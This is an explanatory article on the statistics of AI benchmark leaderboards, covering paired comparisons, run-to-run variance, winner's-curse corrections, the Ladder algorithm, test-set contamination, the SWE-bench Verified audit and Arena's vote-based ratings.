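On most leaderboards, however, both models answer the same questions. If the selection happens to be easy, both scores rise and the difference barely changes. With a correlation of *ρ* between the two models' results, the standard error of the difference is

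$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho \, SE_A \, SE_B}$$

If the correlation is 0.5 and the two standard errors are equal, the standard error of the difference equals that of a single score, and the necessary lead falls from 5.4 to 3.8 points. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found roughly this relationship on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. A reader who has only the published scores can therefore use one model's standard error as a rough guide to the standard error of the difference.

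Somebody who has the individual answers can do better by counting the questions that only one of the two models got right. Call these counts *W*ₐ and *W*ᵦ. The lead, measured in standard errors, is approximately

$$z = \frac{W_A - W_B}{\sqrt{W_A + W_B}}$$

Suppose model A gets 385 of 500 questions right and model B gets 375. The lead is 2 points in every row of this table:

| Only A right | Only B right | Lead in standard errors |
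|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 70 | 0.8 |

Only the first row passes the usual threshold of 1.96. Chance would rarely produce a 15 to 5 split on 20 questions where the models disagree, but it could easily produce an 80 to 70 split on 150. Readers can't tell which case applies from a leaderboard that shows only 77% and 75%. Giving each model its own error bar doesn't solve this, because two bars can overlap even when a paired comparison finds a clear difference.

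Detecting a small difference between models takes a large test, even with pairing. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true 3-point difference 80% of the time, under assumptions meant to be realistic. Many agent benchmarks are much smaller, and Wang notes that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks.

### Variation between runs

The same model can also score differently on the same questions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified with three open models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with one scaffold and unchanged settings.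 If a paper had reported the lower score for an old method and the higher one for a new method, the five-point difference would have looked like solid progress.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Rounding and the way a server groups requests can still change a token, and two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

The standard error for a single run already includes this variation, so adding it on top would count it twice. Devstral 2, the strongest of the three models, averaged 63.5% with one scaffold, and its runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.2 points. Since variances add, about a quarter of the variance came from randomness between runs and the rest from the choice of tasks. Averaging over unlimited reruns of the same 500 tasks would therefore only reduce the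 standard error from 2.2 to about 1.9 points.

Reruns help much more for comparing two similar models. Most of the error from the choice of questions then cancels out, but the randomness in each model's answers does not, and Wang finds that this randomness is usually the larger part of the remaining error. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the smallest significant difference between models scoring near 50% is about 11 points with separate standard errors and 8 when scores are paired by problem. If each model also answers every problem many times, it falls to between 2 and 4.

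Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Those runs all use the same tasks, so they cannot show whether the gain would hold on new ones. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals because they reflect only the variation between runs. A model that always gave the same answers would have an interval of zero width, however few tasks it had attempted.

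Noisy scores don't always change the ranking. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up existing programs, reports three rounds with eight recent agents. Hy4-Preview's score ranged from 32.7% to 40.2%, but it came first every time. Second and last place also stayed the same, and only agents with similar scores changed places.

### Why the top score is too high

Any single model's score is about as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest score among several models is more likely to be too high. Suppose ten models would each get exactly 75% of all possible questions right. On a test of 500 questions, their scores would scatter around 75%, and whichever model came first would have done so by luck, since none is better than the others.

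The average size of that luck follows from the distribution of the largest of *k* random errors. If the errors are independent and follow the normal curve, the expected maximum, in standard errors, is

$$c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, k \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{k-1} \, dx$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve at *x*, and Φ the share of the curve below *x*. The largest error is *x* if one of the *k* errors is *x* and the other *k* − 1 are smaller. For ten models the result is 1.54, so the winner's score overstates its ability by 1.54 × 1.9, or about 3.0 points. A reader would see a leader at 78% when every model in the table deserves 75%.

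The inflation of the winner's score is called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions for oil leases, in which the company that most overestimates a field's value tends to win and pay too much.

Real models tend to find the same questions hard, which weakens the effect. Each error can be split into a part that all models share and a part of the model's own:

$$\varepsilon_j = SE \left( \sqrt{\rho} \, C + \sqrt{1-\rho} \, E_j \right)$$

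The shared part *C* raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no influence on who wins. Only the models' own parts, *E*ⱼ, do, and the expected overstatement becomes

$$c_k \cdot SE \cdot \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the 3.0 points shrink to 1.3. These are the expected overstatements, in points, for equally good models at 75% on 500 questions:

| Number of models | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
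|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The models on a leaderboard are never all equally good, and one that is far ahead doesn't need luck to win. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the winner's curse on AI leaderboards, simulated many 500-task tests of two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%. The winning score averaged 51.5%, about 1.2 points above the winner's true rate, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true rates were 50% and 60%, the expected overstatement was less than 0.01 points. The curse is therefore worst when models are close, which is also when people consult a leaderboard to decide between them.

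### Estimating the inflation on a real leaderboard

Xu and colleagues apply the idea to every position in the table. The bias at position *k* is the average error, over many possible selections of tasks, in the score found there:

$$B_k = \mathbb{E}[S_k - T_k]$$

where *S*ₖ is the observed score of whichever model lands in position *k*, and *T*ₖ is that model's true score. In a group of equally good models, those near the top of the group have inflated scores and those near the bottom have scores that are too low.

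The true scores are unknown, so researchers have to estimate the bias from the existing tasks. The standard method is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of tasks from the old one, so that some tasks repeat and others are left out, and then ranks the models again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the ranking depends on which tasks were selected.

The ordinary bootstrap works badly for close races. Suppose two equally good models scored 79% and 77% by chance. Every new set comes from the tasks that produced this gap, so the gap counts as real and the lucky model wins too often. Xu and colleagues therefore use an *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap, which draws fewer tasks than the benchmark has. The smaller sets are noisier, and the noise swamps small gaps between models but leaves large ones visible. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, the procedure is:

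1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats. The number is 500 to the power of 0.9.
2. Rank all models on those tasks.
3. For each position, take the score of the model that landed there and subtract the same model's score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500), because errors are larger on the smaller sets.
5. Subtract the result from the published score in that position.

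The same draws show how often each model lands in each position. A model's rank interval covers the middle 80% of its positions. To form tiers, Xu and colleagues go down the table and add each model to the current tier as long as all the intervals in that tier share at least one rank. The first model that would break this rule starts a new tier.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) computes rank intervals from paired tests instead. If 3 of the other 19 models are significantly better than a given model and 10 are significantly worse, its true rank is probably between 4 and 10. In the paper's simulations, rank intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Coverage for the paired-test intervals stayed at 98% even with ties.

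### SWE-bench Verified and 13 other benchmarks

On 27 February 2026, the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 173 entries, and two agents built on Claude 4.5 Opus shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was inflated by 0.9 points, which gives a corrected score of 78.3%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed agent came first in 26.4%. Thirteen entries shared the top tier.

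The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of these increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points, so each amounted to four tasks or fewer. A paired test could not have confirmed any of the seven. Even if a new agent solved four extra tasks and lost none, two equally good agents that differed on four tasks would have all four favor the same agent one time in eight. The seven may still have been real improvements, because the previous record was also a winner's score and probably inflated too, and the estimate of 0.9 is for the leaders of February 2026, not for those of each earlier date.

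The study covers 14 benchmarks from five families, with data from between August 2024 and April 2026. These are seven of them:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Adjusted | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 of 7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 of 14 |
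| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 of 208 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |

Across all 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranges from 0.09 points on WildBench to 3.86 on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, and it exceeds 1 point on seven. On 12 of them, several models share the top tier. The largest adjustments are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The telecom test is also small, but its leader was far enough ahead to be alone in the top tier.

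### How far to trust the correction

To test the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the correction on one half, then looked up the models' scores on the other half, which had played no part in choosing the winner. The leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks before correction and 0.73 points after. Both errors are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks, because scores based on half as many tasks are noisier.

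The results for individual benchmarks are less consistent. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. For second place, the method turned an overstatement of 0.66 points into an understatement of 0.72, which is no improvement. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, 3.2 of the original 7.8 points of inflation remained.

A correction that is right on average can still be off for a particular winner. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the method reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the root-mean-square error of a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The adjusted 78.3% is therefore a better guess than 79.2%, but it could easily be off by a point or two.

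The theory behind the method assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between them. Xu and colleagues present this as a simplification and concede that the correction can leave some bias or overshoot when the differences between models are about as large as the noise. The correction can also overshoot when one model is clearly ahead. In the example with true rates of 50% and 60%, it subtracted 0.18 points from a score that needed almost no correction.

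The size of the top tier depends heavily on the settings. It grows from 13 entries to 29 when the rank intervals cover 99% of positions instead of 80%. The 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects, and tasks from one project may be hard or easy for the same agents. When Xu and colleagues let all tasks from a project vary together, the top tier shrank to 4 entries. With so few projects, this result is a rough stress test, not a better estimate. The inflation was more stable, at 1.16 points compared with 1.12 for first place alone (the 0.9 points are an average over the two tied positions). Drawing fewer tasks each time would have raised it to as much as 1.91 points.

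The correction covers only luck in the selection of tasks. It treats the agents' answers as fixed, so it leaves out how their answers might change in a new run. It also can't detect answers that leaked into a model's training data, faults in the tasks, or developers who try several versions in private and submit only the best.

### Which pairs have a clear winner?

Huang examined whether the same leaderboard's public results show which entry is better in each of the 45 pairs among the top ten. A clear winner had to lead by at least 2 points, with a 95% interval for the difference that excluded zero. Huang weighted each software project equally because users may work on a different mix of projects from the benchmark's.

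Only 5 of the 45 pairs had a clear winner. In one more, the result depended on how much weight each project received, and the other 39 were unresolved. Some of the 5 may be false positives, because 45 separate tests at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average even if all ten entries were equally good. When Huang widened the intervals so that all 45 would hold at once, no pair had a clear winner.

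These rules are stricter than a simple test of which agent is better. A lead of 1.5 points counts as unresolved however precisely it is measured, so a larger benchmark would not settle all 39 pairs. Weighting projects equally also adds noise, because a project with few tasks counts as much as one with many. Equal weights put the third-placed agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, at 78.0%, ahead of one of the two leaders, which fell to 76.8%. But both intervals ran from about 69% to more than 83%, so the new order is no more certain than the old one.

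Among other agent leaderboards, tau2-bench had no clear winner in any of the six pairs formed by four systems, but AgentRewardBench had one in four of six pairs. Unclear comparisons are also concentrated among agents ranked close together. Xu and colleagues divide the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified into 15 tiers, so the leaderboard separates strong agents from weak ones well but can't put the strongest in order.

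### The price of a more certain winner

A benchmark's designers can reduce the inflation by adding tasks. Like the standard error, it shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes about four times as many. Xu and colleagues calculate how many tasks SWE-bench Verified would need to bring the expected inflation of first place down to a given level:

| Expected inflation | Tasks needed |
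|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 631 |
| 0.5 points | 2,522 |
| 0.25 points | 10,086 |
| 0.1 points | 63,035 |

The table assumes that the new tasks resemble the old ones and that the entries stay the same. If an agent cost one dollar per task, testing all 173 entries would cost $86,500 on 500 tasks and about $436,000 on 2,522. Somebody would also have to find about 2,000 more software faults and write reliable tests for the repairs.

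It takes fewer runs to retest only the leader, on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Its score on those tasks is free of the winner's curse, for the same reason that the second half of the tasks was a fair check in the validation study. The new score still has an ordinary standard error, and the new tasks have to be as hard as the old ones.

Publishing each model's result on every question takes almost no extra work and lets anyone run a paired test. Leaderboard operators can use the same data to show rank ranges. The leaderboard in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which ranks systems that identify a word's meaning in a sentence, already shows these ranges and treats its top systems as a single band. Its ranges come from a bootstrap, so they may be too narrow if some systems are equally good. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) proposes intervals that stay valid however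 often people check a table as results come in, and tests them on data from 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

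## Repeated use of a test set and contamination

Standard errors and corrections for the winner's curse assume that the test questions have no influence on the models, but on a public leaderboard they usually have some. A team that repeatedly submits a model and changes it in response to the score may end up with a model that suits those questions better than others of the same kind, which is called adaptive overfitting. Language models have a second problem, contamination, in which test questions or their answers were in the training data.

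### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Take a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes, and a leaderboard that shows the exact score of every submission. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

1. Submit 400 lists of random answers. Each scores about 50%, but chance moves a typical list about 0.4 points up or down.
2. Reverse every answer in the lists that scored below half, so that a list with 49.6% becomes one with 50.4%.
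3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the 400 lists now give.

Each list is now right on any given question with a probability of about 0.504. On average, 201.6 of the 400 votes go to the right answer, with a standard deviation of 10. That small lead makes the majority right noticeably more often than wrong. For *k* lists and *n* questions, the expected score is about

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

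where Φ is again the share of the normal curve below a value. For 400 lists this gives 56%. On new questions, the same entrant would score 50%.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe this attack in a weaker form, which drops the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them and would reach about 54.5% here. The damage grows quickly with the number of submissions:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote after reversing |
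|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% |

The best single list shows the ordinary winner's curse, which barely grows. The vote does much better because it uses the information all the scores give about the hidden answers. A team that keeps every change that raises its test score and drops every change that lowers it is doing something similar, though nobody builds a real model out of random answers.

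### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's defence is to reveal fewer scores. Their algorithm, the Ladder, computes each new score privately and compares it with the entrant's best so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old best score again. An attacker with 400 random lists then gets the same reply almost every time, so can't tell which lists to reverse.

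The guarantee covers the best score on display. With high probability it is close to the true score of the best submission so far, however cunningly the entrant chose the submissions. Up to constant factors, the largest errors for the Ladder and for an ordinary leaderboard under attack are

$$\text{Ladder: } \left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3} \qquad\qquad \text{ordinary: } \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/2}$$

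The proof works by counting the different submissions that the Ladder's replies could lead an entrant to make. With a margin of one point, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, which limits the number of possible sequences of replies and therefore the number of such submissions. The test set only has to be accurate for those submissions.

The guarantee is weak. With 400 submissions and 10,000 questions, even the best margin ensures only that the displayed score is within about 16 points of the true score with 95% probability, a larger error than the attack itself causes. But the guarantee weakens only slightly as submissions increase. With 400,000 submissions the figure is about 19 points, while an ordinary leaderboard would by then have revealed every answer.

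The Ladder did far better in Blum and Hardt's simulation than its guarantee. They attacked a leaderboard that calculated scores from 4,000 of 12,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard showed a strongly inflated score, even though the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. The Ladder's score was no higher than luck would be expected to produce when picking the best of many random lists.

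Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. A few entries in the top ten changed places, but none of the differences were statistically significant. One weakness is that entrants can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also hides real but small improvements.

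### New photographs for old benchmarks

The theory suggested that popular test sets should have worn out long ago. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked by making new test sets, with 10,000 photographs for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They followed the original recipes closely. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid online workers nearly the same instructions for picking out the right ones. Then they ran old and new models on both versions:

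| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The models' ranking hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both versions of ImageNet, and PNASNet went from first to third.

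Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here *L* is a model's error rate, *S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* are the much larger populations of pictures they were drawn from. The first part is adaptive overfitting, the second is any difference in difficulty between the populations, and the third is sampling error, which is about one point for test sets of this size.

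For a single model, nobody can separate the first part of the drop from the second, but comparing models helps. Later models lost the least accuracy, although they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images and should have lost the most if overfitting had caused the drop. Each extra point on the old test set went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

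Recht and colleagues therefore think that the new pictures were slightly harder. To see how much selection matters, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. Models scored 2 points higher than on the original test set when given the pictures that the most workers had recognised, but 12 points lower on average when given the main set. The labels in both sets were all correct. The choice of pictures can easily change a score, but it doesn't fully explain the drop, because workers recognised the pictures in the main set slightly more often than the original ones.

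The study could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same number of points. Kaggle's contests are a better test for this because the public and final rankings normally use random parts of one test set, which do not differ in difficulty. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings in 120 contests. Of the 34 that measured accuracy, all but one showed close agreement between public and final scores across all submissions, and in that one the organisers had not split the data at random. The contest with the most submissions had 35,247.

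The results were less clear among the top 10% of submissions, where some contests had gaps of about a point and large gaps were more common than chance would predict. This may be partly because many entrants use the same software, so their errors are not independent. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that any overfitting typically accounted for less than one point of accuracy. The clear exceptions were contests with very little data, such as a public test set of 90 items or recordings from only seven people.

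There are two main explanations for why so much reuse did so little harm. The first is that researchers behave as if a Ladder were in place. They mostly care whether a model beats the record, and ignore the small changes in score that an attacker would exploit. The second is that models trained in the ordinary way on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves few ways to do well only on the test set. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favor either explanation. Kaggle's entrants also had a reason to avoid overfitting, since only the final ranking decided who won.

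### Practising for the exam

Both studies examined models whose training data did not normally include the test items. Language models, however, learn from web pages, which include many benchmarks. A developer can search the training data for exact copies of the questions, but *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in their tasks, cites research showing that such a search misses paraphrased questions. Other datasets may also draw on a benchmark without repeating its wording.

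A model that has never seen a benchmark's questions may still have been trained on similar material. Working through hundreds of similar exam papers isn't cheating, unlike seeing the exam itself in advance, but a pupil who has done so will probably beat an equally able one who has never seen a multiple-choice question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this kind of preparation "training on the test task". They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

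They measured its effect on 56 base models, which are language models before any extra training as chatbots. The test was MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about then began to mention practices such as adding questions and answers to the training text. They estimated the newer models' lead with the equation

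$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

where *A* is accuracy, *C* the computing power used in training, *r* the score from guessing, and *ε* random noise. Accuracy starts to rise once log *C* passes the threshold *c*ₑ, and *α* is how fast it rises. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

Then they gave every model the same practice, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested again. As a check, they also took older models, gave only one copy of each the practice, and compared the copies:

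| Difference in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice alone could produce a lead like that of the newer models, and equal practice removed it both times. Changing the layout of the questions could also create or remove a lead. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by comparing how probable the model finds each answer, without listing the options. Scored this way, newer and older models were within about a point of each other. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options in the style of MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorised questions can't easily explain a gap that appears when only the layout changes. On MMLU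 itself, the newer models' lead nearly vanished without the list of options. Much of that lead therefore came from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than greater knowledge.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics as well as prepare it for the test. If newer models had simply learned more mathematics from better training data, giving the older ones those problems might have closed that gap too. The experiment shows that the newer models' advantage was easy to copy. It doesn't show that the advantage was worthless, since someone who wants a model to solve problems today has no reason to prefer one that would need more training first.

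Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score available at each level of computing power, with and without the models released since November 2023. Once all the models had received the same training for the test task, the improvement from the newer ones shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

### Rankings after equal preparation

If unequal practice distorts rankings, giving every model the same practice should make the rankings from different benchmarks agree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 trained models, and then ranked the copies trained for each benchmark on its test questions.

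They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Two identical rankings have a tau of 1, and two unrelated ones about 0. Without preparation, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they put roughly 76% of pairs of models in the same order. With equal preparation, the average was 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55 before preparation, so a buyer looking for a good mathematics model could have seen quite different rankings depending on which benchmark they used. With equal preparation, their tau rose to 0.84.

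Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the extra training did not simply make the models more alike. They ranked the untouched base models by how well they predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. This ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.78. For models that had already been trained as assistants, the figure was only 0.51.

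Model size may account for much of the agreement, though. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and a model with 200 times as many parameters as another will outscore it on almost any test. The study doesn't show whether leading models of similar size would rank as consistently. Most researchers couldn't find out, because some companies don't let outsiders train their models easily and many newer benchmarks have no training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for training questions by preparing models with reinforcement learning that uses no training data for the task. This method brings the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks into much closer agreement.

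Hardt, who took part in both studies of practice, uses these experiments in his general argument about benchmarks. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* quoted him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and reported that he thinks they are broken but fixable. His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats rankings, rather than individual models' scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks. The ImageNet replication fits this view well, since the models kept their order although every score fell. For language models, even the order is reliable only if the models had comparable preparation, which the usual leaderboard doesn't provide.

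### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified went from a standard test to a discredited one in 18 months. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, drew its tasks from bugs and their fixes in 12 open-source software projects. Some of the tasks were impossible, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and released the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported a score on it for every major model.

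OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

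They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. Roughly 49 had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the task. About 26 others had tests for things the task hadn't specified. One of these described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests covered three. The remaining seven had other defects.

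The 59.4% applies only to the hardest tasks, and OpenAI didn't audit the others. The 82 tasks it found faulty are about 16% of all 500. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

The audit also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 rounds, trying to draw out details that could only have come from their training data. All three reproduced the repair or exact details for some tasks. Gemini produced much of a task's text and the corrected line of code when given only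 the task's ID number.

The two defects made each other worse. A capable model can solve a fair task without having seen the repair, but when the tests require a name that appears nowhere in the task, remembering the repair is almost the only way to pass. A higher score near the top of the table could therefore easily be the result of remembering more repairs.

OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it gives no figure for the effect, so how much memorization raised their scores is unknown. The models may also have learned the repairs from the software projects, which developers have good reasons to use as training data. OpenAI was also judging a test on which it competed, although its own models were among the contaminated ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still covers 484 of its tasks.

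### Which remedies work

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct protection against contamination. OpenAI cites the example of its benchmark GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. This is expensive, and secrecy stops outsiders from looking for faulty items, whereas anyone could inspect the test that required `get_annotation`. Hidden answers also don't prevent adaptive overfitting, as the 400 random lists show, so the operator still has to limit submissions or reveal fewer scores. Developers can also practise for the kind of task without seeing the questions.

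Fresh questions prevent contamination for a while, since a model can't have read text written after its training ended. But new questions are rarely exactly as hard as old ones. Different ways of choosing ImageNet photographs changed scores by 14 points, far more than most new records do, so an operator who replaces the questions has to rerun the old models too. Some researchers have proposed benchmarks that keep adding questions the current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

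A canary string is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This method takes almost no effort, but it depends on developers doing the search, and it fails when somebody copies a question without the string. A canary string could not have been enough to protect SWE-bench Verified, because the repairs were also in the public code of the 12 projects, where no canary marked them. OpenAI recommends combining strict filtering with password protection for the files.

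The last remedy is for developers to publish what they checked. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. It also lists which texts were compared. A check like this can catch paraphrases that a search for exact copies would miss, but it covers only those training tasks, not the data used earlier to train the underlying model.

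Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most language models have no public figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests. Outsiders can't calculate the overlap because they don't have the training data. They can question a model, as OpenAI did. If the model recites a repair, it must have been trained on it, but it may also have been trained on repairs it doesn't recite.

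## Leaderboards built on human votes

Arena, which opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, gets a constant supply of new questions because its visitors bring their own. They can vote for the better of two anonymous answers, for a tie, or for "both bad". Votes cast after the site reveals the models' names don't count towards the ranking. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), visitors had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026.

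### From votes to ratings

The site's founders explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every AI model a rating *R* and assumes that A beats B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Only the difference between two ratings matters, so adding 1,000 points to all of them would change nothing.

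| Lead in points | Expected share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

To find the ratings, a program searches for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. It maximises

$$\sum_{\text{votes}} w \, \log P(\text{winner beats loser})$$

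where the weight *w* stops pairs that visitors see often from dominating the result. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

The formula can also rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C, then A's rating is 200 points above C's, and A should win 76% of comparisons with C. That prediction assumes that a single scale can describe all three models. It could fail badly if visitors mostly asked A and B for code, and B and C for poems.

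### What votes measure

A fixed test needs a right answer or a program that can check the response. Many ordinary requests, such as a cover letter or advice about a quarrel, have neither. People can still say which of two cover letters they would rather send, and their choice reflects clarity and tone, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. *Chatbot Arena*, a set of slides by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues about the site of that name, calls human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric".

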